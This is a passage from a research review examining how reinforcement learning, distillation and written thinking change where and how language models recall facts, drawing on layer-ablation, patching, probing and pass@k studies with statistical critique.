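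On the mathematics problems, a few layers mattered much more than the rest. Removing layer 23 from the Qwen models, or layer 15 or 18 from the Llama models, cut accuracy by as much as 60% to 80%, and the same layers mattered most in all the variants. On TriviaQA, no layer stood out. The largest drops were 10% to 30%, and the pattern looked much the same before and after each kind of training. Nepal and colleagues conclude that pre-training determines which layers are important and that later training doesn't change this.

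This is the best available evidence that reinforcement learning causes no large reorganization of factual recall, because it comes from matched pairs and tests recall directly. But it is weak evidence about which layers a fact appears in, because a flat pattern across layers can hide a shift. Suppose a base model retrieves a fact in layers 10 to 14 and a reasoning model in layers 16 to 20. If the remaining layers can make up for the loss of any single one, removing layers one at a time will cause only small drops in recall in both models. Switching off several consecutive layers at once, as Geva and colleagues did with MLP blocks, would be a more sensitive test.

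The claim that factual recall has no critical layers also needs an exception for the earliest layers, because the models cannot write coherent text without them, let alone answer trivia questions. Nepal and colleagues found that the Qwen models could not write coherently without layer 1, nor could the Llama models without their first two layers.

Differences in prompts complicate some of the comparisons. The Qwen base, chat and reinforcement-learning models were told to answer directly and concisely. The Llama base and reinforcement-learning models were prompted with "Let's think step by step", while the Llama chat model was told to answer directly. Both distilled models were told to think first. The matched base and reinforcement-learning models in each family therefore shared a prompt, but only the Qwen pair was told to answer without reasoning.

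The scoring was also lenient. An answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the response, which could run to 8,000 tokens. A distilled model that considered five names in its chain of thought and settled on the wrong one would still get credit if the right name was among the five. In addition, a difference of less than about 4 percentage points between two scores could easily be noise, because with 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

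In a more exploratory analysis, Nepal and colleagues grouped the token states at each layer into clusters and compared the clusters with those at the first layer. The grouping changed sharply near the critical layers for mathematics but stayed fairly constant for trivia. However, the trivia prompt contained 20 questions with their answers, so this result describes how the models organize text they have been given rather than how they retrieve a missing answer.

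### Does distillation spread reasoning over more layers?

Song and colleagues, who found that the measured effect of removing layers on general knowledge depends heavily on the scoring method, also compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek's distilled version. The two models are a matched pair, but the task was GSM8K, so the results concern arithmetic reasoning rather than factual recall. They claim in their introduction that distillation spreads reasoning capacity more evenly across layers and makes the model more robust to losing one.

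The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that the overall pattern of sensitivity to layer removal persisted after distillation, much as it did in the experiments by Nepal and colleagues. Both models were very sensitive to the removal of early and middle layers, with accuracy falling by 60 percentage points or more in the worst cases. The distilled model started with higher accuracy and was slightly more robust in its deeper layers.

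Song and colleagues then disabled individual attention heads in the distilled model. The largest drops in GSM8K accuracy were about 3 percentage points at layer 12, 1.5 at layer 18 and 0.8 at layer 30. The researchers infer that a few specialized heads are responsible for much of the reasoning. Effects this small support that conclusion only weakly, especially at layer 30. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a drop of 0.8 points is about 11 problems, and the largest of 32 such differences could be that big by chance.

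They also swapped attention output projections between the models. In each layer, this matrix determines what the attention block adds to the residual stream. Putting the base model's matrix into the distilled model, one layer at a time, lowered the score by up to 6 points in the early and middle layers and only a little in the later ones. The reverse swap raised the score slightly in the middle layers.

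When Song and colleagues replaced layers of the distilled model cumulatively, accuracy fell by up to 40 points after the first few replacements. They take this as evidence that the early layers are critical to the model's reasoning. But some of the drop may come from a mismatch between the replaced layers and the rest, as with Du and colleagues' failed transfers from chat models to base models. Swapping layers in the other direction produced steady gains instead of a sudden jump, which also makes it less likely that a few early layers alone hold the reasoning ability.

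### A patching experiment on memorized answers

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) copies states between a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the same model after reinforcement learning. Earlier research suggests that this mathematics model had seen some test problems and their answers during pre-training. Its scores on those tests rise even when reinforcement learning rewards it at random or for wrong answers. Yan and colleagues argue that such training teaches the model to retrieve answers it had memorized. Although every question in the experiment is a mathematics problem, it is a useful analogy for factual recall because memorized answers and facts both come from the weights.

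Yan and colleagues copied the activity of individual blocks from the trained model into the base model and measured how much of the accuracy gain this recovered. Copying MLP outputs worked better than copying attention outputs. Recovery stayed high up to layers 18 to 20 of the 28-layer model, then dropped sharply at layer 21. They propose that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a memorized answer and that later layers adapt to the resulting signal. Llama-3.1-8B, which showed no sign of having memorized the problems, had no comparable pattern.

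Swapping weights gives a less tidy picture. The table shows accuracy on problems that they classified as memorized, from two test sets.

| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 78% | 50% |
| After reinforcement learning | 98% | 88% |
| Trained model with the base model's MLP weights in layers 18–20 | 86% | 72% |
| Base model with the trained weights in layers 18–22 | – | 46% |

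Restoring the original weights in layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath, so those layers contribute to the gains. But when Yan and colleagues kept the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22 and restored the original weights in all the others, accuracy on MinervaMath was below that of the base model. The changes in layers 18 to 22 alone are therefore not enough to retrieve the answers.

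Yan and colleagues define a problem as memorized if the model got it wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, yet in the table the base model solves 78% of the MATH-500 problems in this group. Random variation between attempts might explain some of this discrepancy, but it is large enough to make the size of the training effect uncertain.

They also used the logit lens on one problem that the trained model answered correctly ("4") in one attempt and incorrectly ("3") in another. In the successful attempt, an early signal appeared at layer 19 and the MLP block at layer 23 strongly promoted "4". In the failed attempt, the signal at layer 19 was weaker. The MLP blocks at layers 23 to 25 still promoted "4", but the residual stream settled on "3".

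This resembles the competition between answers described earlier more than overwriting. The example comes from a single problem and only from the trained model, so without the same readings from the base model, it can't show whether reinforcement learning made such competition more or less common. Rewards unrelated to correctness may also have different effects from ordinary reasoning training.

### Better recall without a record of the layers

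Reinforcement learning can improve factual recall even when the model writes no chain of thought. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models to answer factual questions directly, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy on the Natural Questions test set rose from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 22.8% to 36.9% for OLMo-2-7B. They removed test questions that asked about the same facts as the training questions, so the models could not have learned the test answers during this training.

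Most of the improvement seems to come from answers that the models could already produce occasionally. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Among questions that the model initially got wrong, training corrected about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct samples, but only 6% to 13% of those with none. The model may have been able to produce some of those answers too, since an answer with a 1% chance per sample has a 28% chance of never appearing in 128 samples ($0.99^{128} = 0.28$).

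These figures describe the output, and at least two different changes inside the model could produce them. In the earlier example, "Canberra" went from 2 logits ahead of "Sydney" at layer 20 to 1 behind at the end. Suppose that after training it ends 1 ahead. Retrieval might have become stronger, so that the earlier layers give "Canberra" a lead of 4 and the later layers still take away 3. Or overwriting might have become weaker, so that the lead at layer 20 is still 2 but the later layers take away only 1. Applying a lens before and after training could distinguish these changes, but Yang and colleagues analyzed only the answers. Their training also rewarded factual answers directly, which reinforcement learning for reasoning does only in part.

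Studies that follow reinforcement learning more closely suggest that its internal effects can be small or confined to certain tokens. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) tracked OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on GSM8K, as first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Probes that detected planted reasoning errors stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 AUROC throughout. A probe for distinguishing early checkpoints from late ones was near chance on the reasoning steps but reached 0.93 at the final answer token.

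That probe shows that the states at the answer token changed, but the change could reflect confidence or format as much as the answer. If factual questions behave the same way, a comparison at the end of the question, like the one by Zhang and colleagues, could miss much of what reinforcement learning does.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well OLMo-2-7B recalled information from the prompt at each stage of post-training. Failures fell from 194 in 400 for the base model to 58 after supervised fine-tuning, then to 49 after preference training and 48 after the final reinforcement learning. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at the fine-tuning stage and then levelled off. The paper also examined an OLMo 3 model trained with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, without prior fine-tuning. Over 2,400 training steps, its recall in one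 of the harder settings fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while newly fitted probes showed no trend. Reinforcement learning can therefore affect whether a model reports something without visibly changing how well a probe can decode it. Whether this extends to facts stored in the weights is unknown.

### Checkpoints that could separate the effects

Laubrock used stitching experiments to trace the handling of negated statements to the middle layers. The study included several reasoning checkpoints that share a base model, OLMo 3 7B, so its design is one of the closest to what a study of factual recall would need. But the models only had to judge statements, whereas a test of recall would leave out the answer and track its rank across the layers.

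The public OLMo 3 checkpoints would suit such a test. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes how they relate to one another, so researchers can choose pairs that differ by one kind of training.

| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Base | RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone |
| Base | Think-SFT | Supervised training on reasoning traces from stronger models |
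| Think-SFT | Think-DPO | Preference training |
| Think-DPO | Think | Reinforcement learning after the two earlier stages |

The RL-Zero checkpoints include versions for mathematics, programming and a general mixture of tasks, so researchers could also check whether the subject of the training affects factual recall. However, the family's chat model, "Instruct", is a poor control because its developers fine-tuned it from Think-SFT, which had already learned from reasoning traces. A chat model without that training would have to come from another family, such as OLMo 2, or from a new training run on the OLMo 3 base model.

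## Why do models trained by reinforcement learning recall more than distilled ones?

QwQ-32B, the reasoning model whose internal states stayed close to the base model's, recalls more facts than DeepSeek's distilled model, whose states moved much further. One explanation is that reinforcement learning gives a model practice at retrieving answers from its own weights, while distillation trains it to imitate another model's text. Experiments on this kind of practice support part of the explanation, but none compares reinforcement learning with distillation on a test of factual recall. In one counterexample, a model trained on reasoning traces recalled more than the model that wrote them.

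### Recall in four versions of one model

The comparison comes from *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, which tested four versions of Qwen2.5-32B on two sets of questions. In MedConceptsQA, the model chooses which of four descriptions matches a medical code. PopQA consists of open-ended questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. Each model answered every question three times and was scored on its most frequent answer.

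| Version | Medical codes, answer only | Medical codes, answer with explanation | Medical codes, guided steps | PopQA, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.1% | 33.2% | 40.4% | 28.1% |
| Distilled | 37.5% | 38.0% | 44.7% | 33.2% |
| Chat | 37.9% | 47.5% | 46.9% | 30.2% |
| Reasoning | 48.2% | 51.3% | 50.5% | 38.6% |

The reasoning model leads the distilled one in every column. Zhang and colleagues also stress that distilled models can fall behind chat models, which is true for the medical codes but not for PopQA. (In another table in the paper, the chat model scores 25.2% on PopQA, which would widen the distilled model's lead.) A third test, on patent codes, had only 94 questions, and the four versions scored between 30% and 35%, too close to rank.

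In the "answer only" columns, the reasoning model still writes its chain of thought before the final answer, and the distilled model presumably does too, while the chat model answers at once. If so, the distilled model needed a chain of thought to match the chat model on medical codes. Alibaba and DeepSeek also used different training data, so the reasoning model's lead could come from the data as well as the method.

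### Guiding a chat model to the answer

If chat models store these facts but fail to retrieve them, a better prompt should help. Medical codes form a hierarchy; code 57.95, for example, belongs to category 57, operations on the bladder. A guided prompt had the model recall the code's structure and assess each of the four options before choosing. With this prompt, the chat model DeepSeek-V3 improved from 54.1% to 71.7% accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on the same base, barely changed (77.8% to 79.2%), so the gap shrank from 23.7 to 7.5 percentage points. For the newer Kimi-K2.5, the gap fell from 20.6 to 3.6 points, and the share of questions the chat version got wrong in all three runs fell from 29% to 6%.

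The prompt supplied no facts about the codes, so the chat models must have stored something useful that they did not use when answering directly. This may have been less specific than the codes' descriptions. For example, the options for code 57.95 were a treatment for eye pressure, the replacement of a urinary catheter, the fusion of a joint and a heart biopsy. Anyone who knows that category 57 concerns the bladder can pick the catheter without having learned what 57.95 means.

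The patent test avoids this by taking its wrong options from neighbouring parts of the classification. On this test, the DeepSeek gap fell from 22.3 points to 2.1, but about a third of that change came from R1 losing 6.4 points. The rest came from V3 gaining 13.8.

It is also unclear whether the hierarchy itself caused the gain. The prompt that asked for an explanation required the answer first, so the explanation could not improve the answer. Only the guided prompt asked the chat models to write before answering. A prompt that allowed free reasoning before the answer, with no mention of a hierarchy, would show how much of the gain came from the guidance.

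Zhang and colleagues looked for more specific evidence of navigation by asking V3 and R1 for the nearest common ancestor of two patent codes in the classification. They scored the path each model wrote by averaging two numbers. The first is the F1 score, which combines the share of named ancestors that are correct with the share of the true path that the model named. The second is the share of the true path that the model gave in the right order. If the true path has three ancestors and a model names only the first and last, the F1 score is 0.80, the ordered share is 0.67 and the path score is 0.73. When the two codes were two steps apart in total, V3 scored 0.865 and R1 scored 0.725. R1 scored higher from four steps onward, and led by 0.107 at six. One would expect this pattern if reasoning training improved multi-step recall, but each distance had only 20 questions.

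### Training on some facts and testing on others

Public models differ in too many ways to show what reinforcement learning contributes, so Zhang and colleagues also trained their own model, starting from the chat version of Qwen3-8B. They chose the questions as follows.

1. They took 5,000 PopQA questions and counted how often the subject and the answer appeared near each other in Dolma, a large public collection of training text.
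2. For training, they kept questions whose subject and answer never appeared together and which the model got wrong in three separate runs. These stand for facts that the model never learned.
3. For testing, they kept questions whose subject and answer appeared together more than 100 times but which the model also got wrong three times. These stand for facts that the model probably saw but could not produce.
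4. They removed any overlap in the kind of fact. The 731 training questions ask about directors, screenwriters, genres, producers and authors, and the 208 test questions about composers, parents, capitals and several other relations.

They then trained the model on the same questions in six ways. In rejection sampling, the model answers each question several times and learns only from its correct attempts. In GRPO, it also learns from the incorrect ones.

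| Training method | When the model's attempts were renewed | Correct test answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on the reference answers | – | 2 of 208 | 0.96% |
| Rejection sampling | Never | 5 | 2.40% |
| GRPO | Never | 7 | 3.37% |
| GRPO | After each pass through the data | 16 | 7.69% |
| Rejection sampling | For every batch | 20 | 9.62% |
| GRPO | Before every update | 21 | 10.1% |

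The gains seem to come from the model continuing to train on its own current answers. Renewing the attempts in rejection sampling made the largest difference, 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 11.5). With renewed attempts, learning from the wrong ones added almost nothing, and GRPO beat repeated rejection sampling by only one question. No training question contained a test fact, so the model can't have learned the test answers during this training.

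A simpler possible explanation is that renewing the attempts provides more usable examples. The model had failed every training question three times, so its first batch of attempts must have contained few correct answers. That would have left rejection sampling with little to train on and GRPO with many groups that had no correct answer to reinforce. As the model improved, fresh attempts would have contained more correct answers. Giving each method the same number of correct attempts would separate the effect of freshness from that of the amount of data.

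The effect is also small. Even with the best method, the model answered only about one in ten test questions correctly, and the confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 7% to 15%. With a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, GRPO reached 7.05% and supervised training reached 0.64%.

Failing three times also doesn't prove that a model can't recall a fact. A model that gives the right answer 20% of the time will miss it three times in a row about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$). Some of the 21 correct answers may therefore be ones the model could already produce occasionally, as seems to be true of most of the gains in *Beyond Reasoning*. Others may be good guesses. Of the 208 test questions, 25 ask for an occupation, religion, sport or country, where a common answer is often right, and the training questions on genre also reward guessing a common answer. Breaking down the correct answers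 by relation would show how many required a specific fact.

The supervised baseline trained the model on bare answers to questions about facts the model had not learned, with a learning rate that the researchers had chosen for its results in reinforcement learning. Distillation would instead train the model on a stronger model's full chains of thought for the same questions. The experiment shows that practice can improve recall, but because it did not include a distilled model, it does not show that distilled models recall less because they lack practice.

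### The distilled model's wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues read 40 wrong answers that DeepSeek's 32B distilled model gave to guided questions about medical codes. In 80% of them, the model wrote words such as "wait" or "alternatively" but never gave up its first guess. In the other 20%, it moved between several options and settled on a wrong one. R1 usually worked through several levels of the code, while the distilled model often stopped at the first or skipped the structure. Zhang and colleagues conclude that distilled models learn the wording of self-correction but not the ability to abandon a mistake.

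Forty wrong answers from one model can't establish that. Any model that is confidently wrong will tend to stay with its first guess, and QwQ-32B's errors might look the same. A fair test would also include the questions each model eventually gets right, and measure how often it corrects a wrong first guess.

One of the published examples is also doubtful. The model identifies code 00.09 as "other therapeutic ultrasound" and keeps that reading after double-checking. That reading is correct, so if the final choice was wrong, the model made the error when matching the description to an option, not when recalling the code.

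### A student that recalls more than its teacher

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to point the other way. Their student model answered trivia questions better than the reasoning model that had written its training data. The researchers mainly wanted reasoning models to state their confidence more accurately, so they sampled a reasoning model's chains of thought on TriviaQA questions, corrected the confidence figures in them, and fine-tuned the base model of the same family on 10,000 of these traces.

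To find out why, they checked whether the right answer, or an accepted alternative name for it, appeared anywhere in the chain of thought. They call the share of traces in which it did the gold recall hit rate, $r$. Accuracy then splits into two parts,

$$\text{accuracy} = r\,a_1 + (1-r)\,a_0,$$

where $a_1$ is the accuracy when the right answer appeared in the chain and $a_0$ the accuracy when it did not. The table gives the results for 1,000 questions with ten attempts each.

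| | Hit rate $r$ | $a_1$ | $a_0$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B, released reasoning model | 0.6998 | 0.8791 | 0.1622 | 66.4% |
| Ministral-3-8B, student trained from the base model | 0.7294 | 0.8889 | 0.1888 | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, released model | 0.7640 | 0.8912 | 0.1962 | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, student trained from the base model | 0.7888 | 0.8915 | 0.2254 | 75.1% |

The higher hit rate accounts for 73% of the accuracy gain in Ministral and 94% in Qwen. In Ministral, the student gave the right answer at least once to 51 questions that the reasoning model never got right, and the reverse was true for 22.

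The measure is simple and needs no other model as a judge, but it counts an answer even if the model mentions it only to reject it. A model that lists more candidates will therefore score higher. The measure also provides no information about layers, because it uses only the text.

Practice on trivia questions doesn't explain the student's advantage. When Xi and colleagues fine-tuned the Ministral reasoning model on the same kind of traces, its accuracy fell to 64.4%. Starting from the base model also gave higher average accuracy on three other sets of factual questions, 23.2% compared with 20.6% when starting from the reasoning model. Xi and colleagues infer that post-training makes some weakly stored facts harder to retrieve without erasing them.

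This does not directly contradict the results for Qwen2.5-32B. Zhang and colleagues compared a reasoning model with a model distilled from a different, much larger one. Xi and colleagues compared a reasoning model with a student trained on that model's answers, so the student may have inherited some of the benefits of its teacher's training. They also tested each released model's entire post-training rather than reinforcement learning alone. For Qwen3-14B, that post-training was mostly distillation, according to Alibaba's report.

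The two studies conflict if we take the first to mean that imitating reasoning traces cannot teach a model to retrieve facts, because the Ministral student learned entirely by imitation and retrieved more than its teacher. The difference may depend on which model wrote the traces. Traces from a model of the same size and family as the student mostly contain facts that the student also stores, whereas traces from R1, which has 671 billion weights, can contain facts that a 32B model never learned. Training copies of the same base model on each kind of trace would test this.

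### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Distillation can also mean training a student to match a teacher's probabilities for the next token in ordinary text. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) studied this method with a one-billion-weight OLMo 2 student and chat models as teachers. When the student started from random weights, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall compared with ordinary training. They also tested distillation during mid-training, a later stage in which developers train on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. Here the student had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. Distillation still improved its reasoning, but it recalled fewer facts than a student that had continued with ordinary training.

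He et al. trace the difference to the teacher's uncertainty. They sorted facts into five groups by how certain the teacher was about the first token of the answer. By the end of pre-training, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the most certain group but 5% of those in the least certain. Most of the facts it still had to learn were therefore ones the teacher could help with least.

The loss function shows why an unsure teacher slows learning. Suppose the student gives the correct token a probability $p_S$ and the teacher gives it $p_T$. If training weights the actual text and the teacher equally, the upward push on the token's logit is

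$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p_S) + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_T - p_S).$$

With $p_S = 0.05$, the push is 0.95 in ordinary training, 0.90 with a confident teacher ($p_T = 0.90$) and 0.50 with an unsure one ($p_T = 0.10$). He et al. measured a similar reduction, to about half, for the facts on which the teacher was least certain. Their remedy uses the teacher only for tokens it is confident about and ordinary training for the rest. This kept about 97% of the factual recall of ordinary training, along with large gains in reasoning.

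DeepSeek trained its distilled models on R1's written traces, not its probabilities, so this mechanism cannot explain their weaker recall. It is more relevant to the smaller Qwen3 models, which were trained to match a larger model's probabilities, though on their own responses rather than ordinary text. The loss may also be temporary. After students with and without distillation went through the same post-training, the gap in recall between them narrowed. With larger teachers it sometimes reversed, partly because the students without distillation lost more recall.

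### Smaller changes to the weights

Reinforcement learning might also preserve facts because it changes the model less. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compares the weights of public models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning, which in this paper includes preference methods such as DPO, left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged (86% for R1-Zero), while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In the two models examined layer by layer, the changes from reinforcement learning were spread fairly evenly across the layers.

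Many weights may appear unchanged only because of rounding. These models store weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.00005 is rounded away. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in a more precise format. The models performed just as well, but no weights stayed unchanged. Reinforcement learning apparently makes many very small changes throughout the network instead of changing only a small part of it.

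Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training. They used each method to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on older tasks almost unchanged, while supervised training lowered them. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model's outputs on the new task, which explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. In the classifier, the size of the changes in weights or internal states explained only 34% to 58%. Large internal changes, like those in DeepSeek's distilled model, are therefore weak evidence that a model has forgotten something.

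Two of their other results fit the recall experiments. On the chemistry task, training only on the model's own fresh, correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, which again suggests that fresh attempts matter more than learning from mistakes. In the image classifier, supervised training on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning preserved old skills as well as reinforcement learning did. Xi and colleagues did something similar with Ministral.

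Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) make the most relevant comparison of the two training methods in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on a single set of mathematics questions, once with GRPO and once on the correct reasoning traces of the larger Qwen3-32B, which this report calls distillation. To measure internal change, they reduced the states at each layer to two coordinates, averaged these over all layers and calculated how far the average had moved from the base model's.

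| | Base | Distilled | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeadQA, health-care exam questions | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| CoQA, questions about a supplied text | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| HaluEval, hallucinated answers | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |
| Internal shift, mathematics | – | 19.2 | 8.5 |
| Internal shift, tasks without much reasoning | – | 38.2 | 36.9 |

On mathematics, reinforcement learning moved the internal states less than half as far as distillation did. On tasks that need little reasoning, the two methods moved them almost equally, yet the distilled model did far worse, so the size of the shift can't explain the difference. Some of the drop probably has nothing to do with knowledge, because CoQA supplies the relevant text, and the distilled model's score of 2.3% on HaluEval looks more like a failure to answer in the expected form than a loss of facts.

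None of these three studies measures factual recall directly. Mukherjee and colleagues tested mathematics, logic and difficult science questions. Shenfeld and colleagues included MMLU and TruthfulQA, which depend partly on facts, but in a set that also tested common sense, instruction following and programming. HeadQA comes closest to measuring recall, and the distilled model lost 2.8 points on it. Averaging over layers also hides where in the network the change occurred.

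### Rewarding false facts

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen errors. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct answer reinforces everything in the chain of thought that led to it, including false statements. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models retain these statements. They used GRPO to train six models from the Qwen3 and OLMo families, either on trivia questions or on questions about stories that all six models had been trained on earlier. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to find false statements in attempts that had reached the right answer, and made each statement one of four options in a multiple-choice question.

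For a false statement $h$ that appeared at a certain point in training, the memorization score is

$$m(h) = \text{average recall at later checkpoints} - \text{recall just before},$$

where recall is 1 if the model picks the false statement and 0 if it does not. If a model did not pick it before that point but did at four of the five later checkpoints, the score is 0.8. The average over all models and both sets of questions was 4.83 percentage points. For false statements about questions that were not used in training, it was 0.17.

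Models retained false claims about as strongly when they retracted them later in the same chain of thought as when they did not, with differences of at most 0.18 points. The effect was larger for difficult questions, and the models became 7.2 points less likely to abstain when asked about the false claim.

The test questions don't include the original chain of thought, so the change must lie in the weights. But each model had produced the false statement itself before the reward reinforced it, so these were not entirely new facts. The effect is modest, and the test may overstate its importance for ordinary use. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the other three options, and unless one of them was the true answer, a model could pick the false statement even if it would assign the truth a higher probability. Atmakuru and Goyal caution that a model may choose a false statement from a list without ever producing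 it unprompted, although they also found that its probability as a free-form answer rose sharply after the reward. They did not look inside the models, so it is unknown whether the false answer is strengthened in the layers where the model retrieves the fact or only in the last layers.

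## Does thinking move recall from the layers into the written text?

A reasoning model can recall more facts than a chat model even if its layers retrieve each fact in the same way, because each token it writes gives it another pass through the layers. If a 36-layer model answers a question directly, anything it retrieves has to reach the output within those 36 layers. If it first writes 100 tokens, each token is fed back in at the first layer, so the answer can depend on up to 101 × 36 = 3,636 layers in sequence. A name that emerges only at layer 35, too late for the remaining layer to use, becomes available to layer 1 once the model has written it down.

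Experiments suggest that written thinking matters for a minority of the facts a model can recall, because it can recall the rest without writing anything first. Most of the evidence comes from models' answers, and only two of the studies below examine internal states.

### Answers that appear only with thinking on

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, switched thinking on and off in three hybrid models: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. Within each model, both modes draw on the same stored facts. The models answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, whose questions follow templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?".

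The researchers scored the answers by pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ samples are all wrong. If 2 of 100 samples are correct, pass@1 is 0.02 and pass@10 is 0.19. Averaged over all questions, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@$k$ with a large $k$ measures how many questions the model can answer correctly at least occasionally.

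Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and the gap often widened as $k$ grew towards 100. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled the score at some values of $k$. If thinking only raised the probability of answers that were already likely, the scores with and without it should converge at large $k$, as those of base models and their reinforcement-learning versions usually do in mathematics and programming. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking lets models reach answers that are "effectively unreachable" without it. But some of these answers may just be rare without thinking, since 100 samples can miss an answer that the model occasionally gives.

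Breaking a question into steps doesn't seem to explain the gain. In SimpleQA-Verified, 903 of the 1,000 questions need only one fact. Questions labeled as multi-step or requiring reasoning did not benefit more than the others, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

### Text without content

To test whether the content of the chain of thought matters, the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's chain with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer from there. Its single-attempt accuracy was 0.262 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.554 on EntityQuestions, compared with 0.206 and 0.457 with thinking off. The model's real chains of thought scored 0.279 and 0.569 on nearly the same questions, so meaningless text produced most of the single-attempt gain.

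Part of the rise from 0.206 to 0.262 could come from thinking mode itself, because the model's training may have contained more examples in that mode. As a control, Gekhman and colleagues ran the same test with the filler sentence written only once. The short filler consistently did worse than the long one, so length matters too. They published this comparison only as curves, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from length and how much from the mode.

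On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler improved performance until the input was about 2,048 tokens long, but performance then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. Filler did worse than real reasoning at every length.

Inserted filler can't get around the depth limit of a single pass, although the researchers describe extra tokens as a way to do so. The model did not write the filler, so none of its output went back into its input. At layer 20, a filler position can use only what layers 1 to 19 have produced at that position or earlier ones. Every path from the question to the answer therefore still goes through the layers once. Filler adds more positions that work in parallel, each of which might retrieve something that attention can pass on. The gain from filler therefore suggests that some of the additional recall still happens within the model's ordinary depth, at positions after the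 question.

When asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, Gemini-2.5-Flash answered 2019 with thinking off and 2018, the correct year, with thinking on. Its chain of thought contained no useful facts, only a restatement of the question and a plan for a web search. Long filler also led to 2018, while a single filler sentence led to a wrong answer. Because the model samples its answers, one question can only illustrate the effect.

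According to Gekhman and colleagues, studies from 2022 and 2023 found that filler did not help the language models of the time, but later work found a benefit after training models to use it. Reasoning training might therefore teach a model to use additional positions. The older models also differed in size and general ability, so this comparison can't establish that reasoning training has this effect.

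### Related facts as cues

The chains of thought mostly listed candidate answers, related facts and plans for a search, and rarely contained a derivation. To test whether the facts help, the researchers had Gemini-2.5-Pro extract them from each chain. They removed any that merely repeated the question or linked it to the correct answer or to the answer the model had given. They then gave the remaining facts to Gemini-2.5-Flash as context, with thinking off. In the control condition, the context was the statement that it contained no factual information, repeated to match the length of the facts.

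The facts worked much better than the control text and recovered most of the pass@k gain from thinking. They worked even better when thinking was on and they replaced the chain of thought. In this setup, they matched full reasoning on EntityQuestions with far less text. The filter left in facts that mentioned the right answer in another context, which could serve as a hint. A stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer reduced the benefit, but the remaining facts still clearly outperformed the control text.

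With thinking off, the model answered "Jitari Malla" when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. It correctly named Birendra when given the first nine kings from its own chain of thought. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming, by analogy with human memory, where one concept makes related ones easier to retrieve. The model could equally have been counting in this example, because the list shows which place it has reached. It isn't always clear whether a model is recalling a fact or working it out, even when a question needs only one fact.

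Recalled facts can also be false. A version of Gemini with web search checked the facts in 100 chains per question. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of chains with only correct facts ended in the right answer, compared with 32.2% of chains with at least one false fact. On SimpleQA-Verified, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%.

Hard questions probably lead to more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared chains for the same question. They kept questions with at least ten chains containing false facts and ten clean chains, plotted the accuracy of the first group against that of the second, and fitted a line. The slope was 0.86 for EntityQuestions and 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified. If the line passes through the origin, then at a slope of 0.86, a question with 70% accuracy in clean chains has about 60% in chains with false facts. This 10-point gap is far smaller than the 39-point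 gap in the pooled data, so difficulty probably explains most of the pooled gap.

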